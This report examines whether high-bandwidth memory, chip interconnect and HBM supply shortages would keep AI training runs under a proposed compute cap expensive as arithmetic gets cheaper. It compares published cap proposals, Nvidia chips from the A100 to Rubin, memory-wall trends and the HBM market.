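# High-bandwidth memory and the cost of AI training under a compute cap

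## Training caps, accelerators and the memory they need

Developers train a large AI model by running examples through it and adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, after each batch. Nearly all of this work is addition and multiplication, and engineers count each addition or multiplication as one floating-point operation, or FLOP. FLOP/s is the number of these operations that a chip or data centre performs each second. FLOP is to FLOP/s as distance is to speed, so a slow machine that runs for long enough can do as much training as a fast one.

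A training-compute cap is a legal limit on the total FLOP that anyone may use to train one model. No such cap is in force. Developers who cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold in the European Union's AI Act may keep training, but they take on extra duties, such as risk assessment and incident reporting (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). Executive Order 14110, which the United States issued in 2023 and later rescinded, required reports but did not ban anything. A treaty does not look close either. When AI companies proposed slowing the development of the largest models in September 2026, President Trump refused on the grounds that America must stay ahead of China (Hsiao, 2026, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*).

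### The limits in published proposals

*Taking control* (2023), an early proposal for a cap on training compute, recommended a worldwide limit of 10^24 FLOP, roughly the training compute of ChatGPT at the time. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight later proposals, four of which set a specific compute limit above which training would be illegal.

The lowest of the four comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of superintelligent AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Some models that anyone can already download were trained with more compute than the ban would allow. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1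 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24.

The comparison lists *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) as proposing a ban at 10^25. The paper itself is looser, giving 10^25 as an example of an initial ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny. Since Koopmanschap co-wrote both papers, the stricter reading is probably intended. The two remaining proposals allow a thousand times as much training as MIRI's. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, is a plan to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. The other proposal is *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the physicist Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025), which starts the limit at 10^27 and lets regulators adjust it.

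| Proposal | Training banned above | Licence or monitoring required above |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | no figure |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Keep the Future Human | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |

Proposed caps count operations because a developer can estimate the FLOP before training starts and inspectors can check the total on monitored chips. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives both reasons. Regulators would like to limit a model's abilities, but nobody can measure those until the model exists. Al Ramiah and colleagues also considered measures of memory and of the links between chips, but judged them too complex and too variable to serve as a clear trigger. The proposed caps therefore restrict arithmetic and set no separate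 limit on the memory a run uses.

A legal limit also needs measures to enforce it. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a version in which states move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track newly made chips, and restrict research that would weaken the cap. That research includes work on training across scattered sites, a field that has also produced some of the ways to train with less memory or slower links.

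### Why a fixed limit raises the question of late entrants

A capped run is a training run that uses all the FLOP a cap allows. It uses the same number of operations from year to year, but the price of each operation may fall. MIRI puts the cost of a 10^24 FLOP run at around a million dollars. Scher and colleagues base estimates of this kind on October 2025 rental prices for Nvidia's B200 chip, and assume the chips achieve half their peak speed in an 8-bit number format. If cost rises in proportion to FLOP, a 10^25 run costs about ten million dollars and a 10^27 run about a billion. These figures cover chip rental but not staff, data or failed attempts.

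Aguirre cites a study in which the price of a given level of hardware performance fell by about 30% a year. At that pace, the million-dollar run would cost about $170,000 after five years and $28,000 after ten, and the billion-dollar run would cost $28 million after ten. A late entrant, meaning a state or firm that starts training large models after the leaders and tries to reach the cap, would only need to wait for the price to fall.

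*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes two effects of cheaper training. Under the "access effect", more developers can afford a model of a given quality. Under the "performance effect", every developer gets a better model for the same money, so the richest ones move ahead again. A cap stops the leaders from using cheaper hardware for larger training runs, but it does not stop others from catching up to the limit.

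Enforcement also gets harder. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the same amount of compute fits into smaller buildings as hardware improves. They estimate that satellites can reliably find a data centre with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip from 2022), but that detection gets much worse below that size. MIRI estimates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. At the same rate, 1,000 H100s would need about 12 days.

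All this assumes that the price of the whole machine falls along with the price of its arithmetic. But an AI chip also has parts that don't do arithmetic, and these have their own prices and limits.

### What is inside an accelerator

An accelerator is a chip package built for AI arithmetic, with its memory attached. Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs are the best-known examples. *How to Think About TPUs*, part of the online book *How To Scale Your Model* by Google DeepMind engineers, describes a TPU as a core for multiplying matrices (tables of numbers) attached to a stack of fast memory. NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* describes a GPU in much the same way.

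The arithmetic units take their data from a small memory on the chip. This memory is SRAM, which holds each bit in a small circuit of transistors. It is very fast, but it takes up so much silicon that a chip can carry only a little. Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, has a 40 MB SRAM cache. The model is too large for the cache, so it is stored in the A100's 80 GB of high-bandwidth memory, which has two thousand times the capacity.

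High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a form of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, which stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor. Manufacturers stack 8 to 16 DRAM dies (single pieces of silicon) on a base die and place the stack beside the processor in the same package. The short distance allows thousands of parallel connections between the two. An accelerator carries several stacks. The full design of the H100's processor has room for six, according to the supercomputing engineer Lockwood.

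The last part is the interconnect, the links that carry data between accelerators, within and between servers. Large training runs use thousands of chips, which must keep exchanging results.

NVIDIA lists the H100 with 80 GB of memory, which can deliver 3.35 terabytes (trillion bytes) per second. The chip's direct links to other GPUs carry 900 GB per second, counting both directions. Its arithmetic units peak at 989 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. The datasheet shows twice that rate, but the higher figure applies only to matrices with a regular pattern of zeros that the chip can skip.

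An accelerator can thus run short in three different ways.

*Capacity* is the number of bytes a memory holds. Google's TPU v6e offers a lot of computation for its price but has only 32 GB of HBM. A model with 31 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 62 GB, so it does not fit on one chip. When the company Sail Research tried to run a model of this size on the v6e, it had to split the model across several chips. Training needs even more memory, because the chips must also hold the optimizer state, which is a set of extra numbers used to update each parameter.

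*Bandwidth* is the number of bytes per second that the memory can deliver. Suppose a model processes a single token (a word or piece of a word). The chip reads each two-byte parameter from HBM and does one multiplication and one addition, which is one FLOP per byte. An H100 reads 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so it performs about 3.35 trillion FLOP/s, a third of one percent of its peak. Adding more arithmetic units would not speed it up.

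*Interconnect* limits training speed when chips finish their share of the work faster than they can exchange the results. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* works through a case in which two chips each multiply half of a pair of matrices and then swap partial sums. Each chip performs 197 trillion FLOP/s, and the link carries 45 GB per second in each direction. The exchange takes no longer than the arithmetic only if the dimension along which the matrices are split is at least 8,755 numbers long. At 4,096, the exchange takes about twice as long as the arithmetic.

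A shortage of memory capacity can also lead to a shortage of bandwidth between chips. The 31-billion-parameter model above doesn't fit in the memory of one v6e, so it has to be spread over several, and the slow links between them then easily become the bottleneck.

### Arithmetic intensity and the ridge point

Two numbers determine whether arithmetic or memory bandwidth limits a computation. A program's arithmetic intensity is the number of FLOP it performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. A chip's ridge point is its peak FLOP/s divided by its memory bandwidth.

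The reasoning behind them is short. The arithmetic takes a time equal to the program's FLOP divided by the chip's FLOP/s, and the memory traffic takes a time equal to the bytes moved divided by the bandwidth. A well-written program overlaps the two, so the longer one sets the pace. Arithmetic takes longer exactly when the program's intensity is above the chip's ridge point. For the H100 the calculation is

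989 trillion FLOP/s ÷ 3.35 trillion bytes/s ≈ 295 FLOP per byte.

To keep an H100's arithmetic units busy, a program must therefore do about 295 operations for every byte it fetches from memory. If it does fewer, memory bandwidth limits its speed and some of the arithmetic capacity goes unused.

Programs reach such intensities by applying each parameter they fetch from HBM to many tokens before fetching the next. When the matrices are large, the intensity of a 16-bit matrix multiplication roughly equals the number of tokens processed together, so an H100 needs a batch of about 300 to reach its ridge point. NVIDIA gives figures for one neural network layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs. With a batch of 512, the layer performs 315 FLOP per byte, just above the H100's ridge point, and with a batch of one it performs 1 FLOP per byte.

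Smaller number formats have little effect on the required batch size. An H100 does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit, which doubles its ridge point, but each parameter takes up one byte instead of two, so the two changes cancel. How To Scale Your Model gives the required batch for one of Google's chips as 240 tokens in 16-bit format and 243 in 8-bit.

The same division gives a much higher requirement for the interconnect. The chips in the two-chip example need to do about 240 FLOP for each byte they read from HBM and about 4,400 for each byte they send over the interconnect.

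The ridge point is a simplification. As Nvidia notes, real programs often read the same data more than once, which lowers their true intensity. Chips also miss their advertised peak for other reasons, and the H100's practical ceiling is 80 to 85% of its peak, according to the Google DeepMind book. The million-dollar estimate assumes a utilization of 50%, meaning that the run achieves half of the chips' peak FLOP/s. The ridge point also varies between chips. The highest value among Nvidia's data-centre chips has risen over the last three designs, according to Modal, a cloud-computing company.

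### The question, and four views of it

If arithmetic became nearly free, what would memory and interconnect still make a capped run cost?

Part of the answer is a matter of time. With infinitely fast arithmetic units, a chip would still have to wait for its memory, and the run would need at least

cap ÷ (arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

chip-seconds. Take a cap of 10^24 FLOP and the H100's memory. A training program that does 295 FLOP per byte could not finish in fewer than about 280,000 chip-hours. One that does 3,000 could finish in about 28,000, if the links between chips kept up. The floor under the price thus depends on how training programs use memory as much as on how fast the memory is.

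Fast memory often accounts for nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025). If that share is right and the price of memory stayed the same, making the arithmetic units and everything else in the package free would cut the cost of such a chip by only about half.

Writers on the subject hold four views of how much this protects a cap. Some of them are compatible.

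- Memory improves more slowly than arithmetic, so it takes up a growing share of the cost of training and slows the fall in price.
- HBM comes from only three makers and will stay scarce, which raises costs for newcomers while, as *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) argues, established firms go on using chips they bought when memory was cheap.
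- Training below a cap does so many operations per byte that arithmetic sets its price, and cheaper arithmetic will bring that price down.
- Engineers can rearrange training to need less HBM, or put cheaper kinds of memory in its place, so a late entrant can work around a shortage.

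## The view that memory falls ever further behind arithmetic

If memory keeps improving more slowly than arithmetic, it must eventually determine how long a training run takes, however fast arithmetic becomes. This reasoning is older than large AI models. Wulf and McKee (1995) applied it to ordinary processors in *Hitting the Memory Wall*, and the problem is still called the memory wall.

### The memory wall of 1995

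Wulf and McKee started from the average time a processor needs to fetch a piece of data. Most fetches find the data in the on-chip cache, and the rest go to the slower DRAM. If p is the share of fetches that the cache can serve, then

average time = p × cache time + (1 − p) × DRAM time.

They assumed that a fetch from the cache takes one cycle (one tick of the processor's clock), that a DRAM fetch initially takes four, and that 1% of fetches miss the cache. Processors were getting 80% faster each year and DRAM only 7% faster, so a DRAM fetch took about two-thirds more processor cycles every year. On these assumptions, the average fetch would take 1.52 cycles in 2000, 8.25 in 2005 and 98.8 in 2010.

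At least one instruction in five reads or writes memory. Once the average fetch takes longer than executing five instructions (five cycles), memory alone limits the program's speed, and a faster processor doesn't help. Wulf and McKee expected processors to hit this memory wall within ten years. Even with a better cache that missed only 0.2% of fetches, they expected it after 11 or 12 years.

They also wrote that their prediction was "probably wrong too", because every earlier forecast of this kind had rested on an assumption that later proved false. According to TU Wien's *The Memory Wall Fallacy*, the faulty assumption here was that the miss rate would stay fixed. Caches grew from kilobytes to megabytes and became more sophisticated, which delayed the wall. HPCwire's *Up Against the Memory Wall* (2008) still predicted that computers would hit it as chips gained more cores.

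For AI training, arithmetic intensity, the number of FLOP a program does for each byte it moves, takes the place of the miss rate. If ridge points keep rising, memory will eventually limit a program whose intensity stays fixed, but not one whose programmers can raise its intensity as fast as the ridge point rises.

### How fast the gap has grown

The best-known figures come from Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Memory Wall*. Over 20 years, the peak arithmetic speed of server hardware rose 60,000-fold, DRAM bandwidth 100-fold and interconnect bandwidth 30-fold. Those increases equal growth every two years by factors of 3.0, 1.6 and 1.4 respectively. The minimum number of FLOP per byte of memory traffic needed to keep the arithmetic units busy therefore rose 600-fold, and the minimum per byte sent between chips rose 2,000-fold.

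In *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), the research group Epoch AI found that the gap widens much more slowly. Across 47 AI chips from 2010 to 2023, FLOP/s doubled every 2.3 years, memory capacity every 4 years and memory bandwidth every 4.1 years. At these rates, the ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth doubles about every five years, compared with every 2.2 years at the rates of Gholami and colleagues.

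Number formats probably explain most of the difference. Epoch's doubling time is based on 32-bit arithmetic for all chips, but a chip's peak speed also jumps whenever its designers add support for smaller numbers. Gholami and colleagues themselves attribute a more than tenfold gain to the move from 32 to 16 bits. That source of growth is running out, because common formats have already shrunk to 8 or 4 bits and Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) says there is little or no room to go lower. Progress within a single format has been steady. In Epoch AI's current data, 16-bit speed rises by 36% a year, again doubling every 2.3 years.

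Suppose a capped run's training program sits exactly at the ridge point today and chip prices stay the same. After ten years at Epoch's 2023 rates, the arithmetic would take a twentieth of the time it takes today, but the memory traffic would still take almost a fifth. The memory wall could therefore help protect a cap, because the cost of the run would fall by about 16% a year instead of 26%.

A program well above the ridge point would not get this protection for a long time. One with ten times the required intensity would stay limited by arithmetic for another 17 years at Epoch's rates, or 7 years at Gholami and colleagues' rates.

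Memory capacity has lagged too. Gholami and colleagues estimate that between 2018 and 2022 the largest language models grew 410-fold every two years, while the memory of a single chip only doubled. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025), in *Scaling the Memory Wall*, argue that developers enlarge their models to fill whatever HBM is available, so memory is always the next bottleneck. A cap would interrupt this cycle, because the compute for a training run grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of data. A fixed number of FLOP therefore also limits how large a model is worth training, at least if the model uses all its parameters for every token, and chip memory could then catch up with model size.

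Some researchers still hold this view. Patel and Singh (2026) conclude in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* that the decisive limit is "not arithmetic but memory". In *Co-Fabric*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), engineers at the Chinese server maker IEIT Systems, extend the claim to the links between chips, where slow exchanges leave accelerators idle even if their own memory is fast enough.

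Much of this evidence comes from running finished models rather than training them. Gholami and colleagues timed three language models processing text on an Intel processor but did not train any. Patel and Singh base their conclusion mainly on text generation, and they say that large matrix multiplications, which make up most of training, are limited by arithmetic. Peng and colleagues tested their own faster links on 64 accelerators, and a finished DeepSeek model ran 30 to 80% faster.

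### Why memory and links improve slowly

Memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic partly because DRAM capacitors are hard to shrink. Each capacitor has to hold enough charge for the chip to detect, so one with a smaller footprint must be taller and narrower, and such shapes are increasingly hard to make. Processor transistors don't need to store charge in this way and have kept shrinking for longer.

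HBM also gives up some density, because each die needs room for the vertical wires that carry power and data up the stack. Patel and colleagues found that ordinary DDR4 memory from the Korean manufacturer SK Hynix held 85% more bits per square millimetre than the company's HBM3.

Bandwidth has a different limit, the length of the processor's edge. A stack of HBM3E, the type in most recent chips, needs more than a thousand wires to the processor and must sit right next to it. Patel and colleagues explain that only two of the four edges are available for stacks, because designers need the other two for connections that leave the package. Smaller transistors fit more arithmetic into the same area but do not lengthen the edge. Nvidia's two latest designs, the B200 and Rubin, make room for eight stacks by joining two large pieces of silicon in one package.

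Moving bits also uses energy. Patel and Singh put a 64-bit read from DRAM at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and an arithmetic operation at only a few. Those figures are for an older generation of chips with memory outside the package. A B200 reads eight trillion bytes per second, which at that rate would take 1,300 to 2,600 watts for memory alone, but the whole package is rated at 1,200 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets*. HBM must therefore be considerably more efficient, though reading each byte still takes power that the arithmetic units could have used.

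Bandwidth is harder to increase on links between packages. A circuit board cannot hold wires as densely as the layer that connects a processor to its HBM, so a link that leaves the package has fewer wires and must send data faster over each one. Signals also fade over distance, especially fast ones. The bandwidth of PCI Express, the standard connection inside servers, rose only from 32 GB per second in 2011 to 128 GB per second in 2023, by Epoch AI's figures.

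Nvidia's own links have kept pace with arithmetic better. They carry 900 GB per second on the H100 and 1.8 TB per second on the B200, and Nvidia now lists 3 TB per second for Rubin. To keep the chip busy, a program therefore needs about 1,100 operations at 16-bit precision for each byte sent over these links on an H100 and 1,330 on Rubin, a much smaller increase than the 20-year trend would suggest.

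### What each generation of HBM changed

Manufacturers have raised the bandwidth of a stack mainly by running its wires faster. The original HBM ran each data wire at about one gigabit per second and stacked four dies, and HBM2 doubled both numbers. Every version up to HBM3E kept the same 1,024 data wires. The table shows later generations as Nvidia uses them. Its speeds per wire are each chip's memory bandwidth divided by the total number of data wires in its stacks, and the makers' rated maximum is often higher.

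| Generation | Example | DRAM layers | Data wires per stack | Speed per wire | Bandwidth per stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2E | A100, 5 stacks | 8 | 1,024 | 3.1 Gbit/s | 0.4 TB/s |
| HBM3 | H100, 5 stacks | 8 | 1,024 | 5.2 Gbit/s | 0.67 TB/s |
| HBM3E | B200, 8 stacks | 8 | 1,024 | 7.8 Gbit/s | 1.0 TB/s |
| HBM4 | Rubin, 8 stacks | 12 | 2,048 | 9.4 Gbit/s | 2.4 TB/s |

HBM4 broke the pattern by doubling the number of wires per stack. 3DTested's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* describes an early plan for Rubin with eight stacks, 6.4 gigabits per second on each wire and about 13 TB/s in total, which implies about 2,000 wires per stack. In the finished chip, each stack delivers 2.4 times the bandwidth of one in the B200, and the extra wires account for a factor of two. Wulf and McKee warned that the remedies they knew of were one-time boosts that delay the wall without changing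 the trend. Doubling the wires looks like one of these, since the next doubling would have to fit along the same edge.

Adding layers to a stack increases its capacity but not its number of wires. Height also limits the number of layers, because a stack must be as tall as the processor beside it. The industry's standards body raised the limit from 720 to 775 microns, which makes room for 16 layers, but 775 microns is also the thickness of a standard silicon wafer. Patel and colleagues say that going to 20 layers would probably require thinner dies and smaller gaps between them. Each added layer also needs a bond that can fail and ruin the stack. If 99% of bonds succeed, about 92% of 8-layer stacks come out intact, 89% of 12-layer stacks and 85% of 16-layer stacks.

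### Ridge points from the A100 to Rubin

If memory were falling steadily behind arithmetic, the ridge point should rise with every new chip. The next table gives each chip's ridge point for 16-bit arithmetic and for the smallest format usable for training on that chip. The last column gives the number of tokens a program must process together to reach the second ridge point, if everything it reads is stored in that smallest format.

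| Chip | Memory bandwidth | Ridge point in 16-bit | Smallest training format | Ridge point in that format | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2.0 TB/s | 155 | 16-bit | 155 | 155 |
| H100 | 3.35 TB/s | 295 | 8-bit | 590 | 295 |
| H200 | 4.8 TB/s | 205 | 8-bit | 410 | 205 |
| B200 | 8.0 TB/s | 280 | 4-bit | 1,125 | 280 |
| B300 | 7.75 TB/s | 290 | 4-bit | 1,740 | 435 |
| Rubin | 19.2 TB/s | 210 | 4-bit | 1,820 | 455 |

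The arithmetic speeds come from Nvidia, except the A100's, which comes from Epoch AI. Where Nvidia quotes a rate that depends on skipping zeros, the table uses half of it. The bandwidths of the H100, H200 and B200 come from SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, and the B300's comes from Nvidia's datasheet for a server with eight B300s. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* puts the rise in bandwidth from the A100 to Rubin at 11-fold, so the A100's bandwidth is inferred by dividing the 22 TB/s that Nvidia was promising for Rubin at the time by 11.

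In 16-bit arithmetic, the ridge point almost doubled from the A100 to the H100. It has not risen since, and Rubin's is well below the H100's. Someone who holds the memory-wall view could fairly object that Nvidia did not build Rubin for 16-bit work. Rubin's 8-bit arithmetic is more than four times as fast as its 16-bit arithmetic, compared with only twice as fast on the H100.

In the smallest format, by contrast, the ratio of arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth rises nearly twelvefold from the A100 to Rubin. But a factor of four cancels out, because a program that switches from 16 to 4 bits also does four times as many operations for each byte it reads. Without that factor, the requirement has grown from about 155 tokens to about 455, a factor of three in six years. Developers usually mix formats and keep some data in larger ones, so the real requirement is somewhat higher. Even so, 455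 tokens is few for a large training run, which is why others hold that arithmetic sets the price.

### What a wider ratio means for the price of a run

The ridge point is partly a design choice. The H100 and the H200 have the same arithmetic speed, and the H200's ridge point is 30% lower only because Nvidia gave it more and faster memory. Nvidia raised the ridge point for 4-bit arithmetic with the B300, which does that arithmetic 50% faster than the B200 but has about the same memory bandwidth.

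Rubin's ratio of arithmetic to memory bandwidth changed before the chip shipped in volume. At its launch in January 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* reported 22 TB/s of memory bandwidth and the same 4-bit training speed that NVIDIA lists today. The bandwidth has since dropped to 19.2 TB/s, which raised the 4-bit ridge point from about 1,590 to 1,820. Gholami and colleagues point out that designers can also give up some peak arithmetic speed for a better balance with memory. Ordinary processors already do this, with large caches and about a tenth of an accelerator's peak speed.

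A high ratio may mean only that arithmetic has become cheaper. Suppose a manufacturer doubles the arithmetic units on a chip without raising its price. The ridge point doubles, but no training run becomes more expensive. A run limited by memory takes as long as before, and a run limited by arithmetic takes half as long. The price of a capped run depends on what a developer pays for each operation and for each byte moved, and both can fall while the ratio between them grows.

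The total memory bandwidth of the world's AI chips has lately grown faster than their arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that the total bandwidth of chips shipped since 2022 is growing 4.1-fold a year, while total computing capacity is growing about 3.3-fold. One reason is that buyers moved from chips like the H100 to chips like the H200. Many of them wanted the bandwidth for running models, but developers can also use the same chips for training.

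Bandwidth per package has also grown much faster than Epoch's older trend. It rose almost tenfold in about six years from the A100 to Rubin, doubling every two years or less, compared with every four years in the 2010s. Part of this increase came from larger packages and more stacks, which cost more, so bandwidth per dollar has improved less.

For a program that does 295 FLOP per byte, the time floor for a 10^24 FLOP run drops from 280,000 chip-hours on the H100 to about 49,000 on Rubin. The memory-limited run is cheaper on Rubin unless a Rubin chip-hour costs more than 5.7 times as much as an H100 chip-hour. That price ratio depends in good part on what HBM costs.

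## The view that HBM will stay scarce and expensive

A developer who buys an accelerator pays for all the HBM in the package, even if memory never slows training. A shortage of HBM can therefore keep a capped run expensive whether arithmetic or bandwidth limits its speed. Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), expects the shortage to continue through 2027, and Samsung, the largest DRAM maker by revenue, also expects tight supply in 2028. HBM is scarce partly because it takes more silicon and more manufacturing work per bit than ordinary DRAM.

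### How makers build a stack

HBM production starts with DRAM wafers, discs of silicon 30 cm across. A factory builds several hundred dies on each wafer, mostly with the same machines it uses for phone and server memory. The factory also etches holes into each die and fills them with copper to form through-silicon vias, the vertical wires of an HBM stack.

A new wafer is as thick as the height limit for a whole stack, so the maker glues it to a carrier and grinds down its back until only a few tens of microns remain and the copper is exposed. The maker then cuts the wafer into dies and keeps the ones that pass an electrical test.

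Next, the maker stacks these dies on a base die and joins each to the one below with thousands of tiny solder bumps. SK Hynix melts the solder for the whole stack in one step, then fills the gaps with a liquid compound that hardens. Samsung and Micron lay a film between the dies and press each one down with heat. Dies this thin bend easily, and a small warp can leave some bumps unconnected.

The base die passes data between the stack and the processor. SK Hynix made its own base dies up to HBM3E. *Will Samsung's HBM take first place next year?* (Kwon, 2026), an article on the Korean news site iNews24, reports that for HBM4 SK Hynix uses an advanced process at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that also makes Nvidia's processors. Samsung makes its base dies in its own 4-nanometre process. HBM supply therefore now depends partly on advanced logic factories, which are also busy. *Samsung: next year's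 HBM is sold out* (Kwon, 2026) reports that Samsung expects demand for its 8-nanometre and finer processes to exceed its capacity in 2027.

The maker tests each finished stack and sends it to a packaging plant, usually one of TSMC's. Machines there place the stacks beside the processor on a silicon interposer, a thin layer of dense wiring. If a stack turns out faulty after this step, the customer may lose the whole package, including the processor. Accelerator designers therefore qualify each maker's product before ordering in volume. They test samples for speed, heat and reliability, and a maker that fails has to change its product and try again.

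### Why a bit of HBM takes so much silicon

Losses compound with each layer, so a slightly worse bonding process wastes many more stacks. If 97% of bonds succeed instead of 99%, only 0.97^12, or 69%, of 12-layer stacks come out intact, and only 61% of 16-layer stacks. One bad bond also wastes the good dies in the rest of the stack, so at 97%, a maker of 12-layer stacks uses about 17 good dies for every 12 it can sell. Makers keep their real success rates secret, so these percentages only illustrate the effect.

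The lower density of HBM dies adds to this. In Patel and colleagues' comparison, HBM3 needed 1.85 times as much silicon as DDR4 for the same number of bits, even if every stack worked. Dividing by a stack yield of 69% raises the ratio to about 2.7.

Micron calls this ratio the trade ratio. In March 2024 it told investors that HBM3E takes about three times as many wafers as DDR5, the current standard memory for servers, to produce the same number of bits. It expected a higher ratio for HBM4.

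HBM will use about a quarter of all DRAM wafers in 2026, according to *HBM4 Prices Set to Double for AI Chip Makers by 2027* (Hart, 2026). Because HBM needs three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, that quarter produces only a tenth of the world's DRAM bits. If makers used the same wafers for ordinary DRAM, total output would be 20% higher. The next generations of HBM will probably need even more silicon per bit. Kwon reports that Samsung listed the larger dies and extra wiring steps of HBM4E and HBM5 among the limits on future supply.

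### Three makers and four large buyers

Three companies make the HBM for leading accelerators: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. The revenue shares in the table come from EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%*. *Samsung strengthens its position in the HBM market in Q2 2026* (Shaik, 2026) attributes the second-quarter estimates to the market researcher Counterpoint Research. The shipment forecasts also come from Counterpoint, as reported by Kwon.

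| Maker | Revenue, Q1 2026 | Revenue, Q2 2026 | Shipments, 2026 | Shipments, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | 58% | 50% | 47% | 39% |
| Samsung | 21% | 33% | 32% | 40% |
| Micron | 21% | 18% | 20% | 21% |

Few companies make DRAM of any kind. The same three firms took 87% of all DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to an estimate by the Taiwanese market researcher TrendForce in Park (2026), *Third-quarter DRAM revenue up 24.5%*. The Chinese maker CXMT took most of the rest. Taiwan's smaller makers, such as Nanya, have grown quickly, but by selling older types of DRAM, which became scarce when the large makers moved to newer processes.

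Even a leading DRAM maker can struggle with HBM, as Samsung did. Dong's *Samsung quotes HBM4 at three times the price of HBM3E* reports that SK Hynix passed Nvidia's qualification for HBM3E earlier than Samsung and reached volume production faster. Samsung announced a 12-layer HBM3E stack in February 2024 but reportedly did not pass Nvidia's tests for it until September 2025. A company that had never made HBM would presumably need longer.

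Samsung has since recovered quickly. Its HBM4 revenue more than tripled between the second and third quarters of 2026, and HBM4 reached 60% of its HBM sales. Its recovery gives accelerator designers a stronger second source, but it has not lowered prices, because all three makers can sell everything they produce.

The buyers of HBM are concentrated too. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's HBM by value in 2025, and more than 90% of TSMC's advanced packaging, but only about 12% of the most advanced logic dies. A chip designer can get more logic dies by outbidding phone and laptop makers, but to get more HBM it must wait for new capacity or win stacks from a direct rival. Packaging was the tighter limit on AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025, but HBM became the bottleneck after TSMC expanded its packaging capacity.

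### Memory's share of the cost of a chip

Epoch AI has also estimated how much of an accelerator's component cost goes to memory. For each AI chip from the four designers, it estimated the cost of the HBM, the logic dies, the packaging and a remainder that includes power delivery. It based these costs on financial disclosures, supplier filings and analysts' reports, and multiplied them by the number of chips produced each quarter. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, each component is counted in the quarter when a designer used it, which comes before the quarter when the finished chip is sold.

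| Component | Share, Q1 2024 | Share, Q4 2025 | Q4 2025 range, own cost varies | Q4 2025 range, all costs vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 52% | 63% | 60–67% | 54–73% |
| Logic dies | 14% | 13% | 10–16% | 9–19% |
| Packaging | 19% | 15% | 11–19% | 9–22% |
| Other | 15% | 10% | 8–10% | 7–12% |

Epoch calculated the narrower range by setting one component's cost to each end of its 90% confidence interval and holding the other three at their middle values. For the wider range, it set the other three to the opposite ends of their intervals. Memory's wider range for early 2024 is 42 to 62%, which overlaps the wider range for late 2025. The rise is more reliable than this overlap suggests, because an error in the assumed price of HBM would probably shift the estimates for both quarters in the same direction.

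Memory has accounted for more than half of component costs throughout this period, and the hardware that does the arithmetic for only about a seventh. Total spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

Memory's share of cost rose mainly because designers put more memory on each chip, rather than because of higher prices. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 GB, about twice as much as the H200. The data end before the price rises agreed for 2027. If the price of HBM doubled and nothing else changed, memory's share would rise from 63% to about 77%.

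These are shares of what the designer pays for components, and the selling price is much higher. *Even Nvidia can't escape cost pressure* (Lee, 2026) reports that Nvidia expects a gross margin of 71 to 72% in its fourth quarter, which implies production costs of 28 or 29 cents per dollar of revenue. If memory made up 63% of those costs, it would account for about 18 cents. This is a rough figure because Nvidia also sells servers and network equipment, but it suggests that memory is closer to a fifth of the price of an Nvidia chip than to two-thirds. The estimate in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that fast memory is nearly half the cost of an advanced chip probably also refers to production cost.

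An accelerator designer's profit margin also determines how much of a rise in memory prices reaches the developer. Nvidia's margin is shrinking as memory gets more expensive, so Nvidia is absorbing part of the increase. *Samsung and SK Hynix confirm their HBM pricing power* (Lee, 2026) reports that AMD plans to split the extra cost with its customers. Scarcer HBM therefore makes accelerators more expensive, but by less than the full increase in memory costs as long as designers have profits to give up.

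### What HBM costs in 2026 and 2027

Customers buy most HBM under contracts that fix the volume and price for the following year. Ordinary DRAM also has an active spot market, where buyers pay the day's price for immediate delivery. A developer who needs a lot of HBM usually has to get it through an accelerator designer that has a supply contract.

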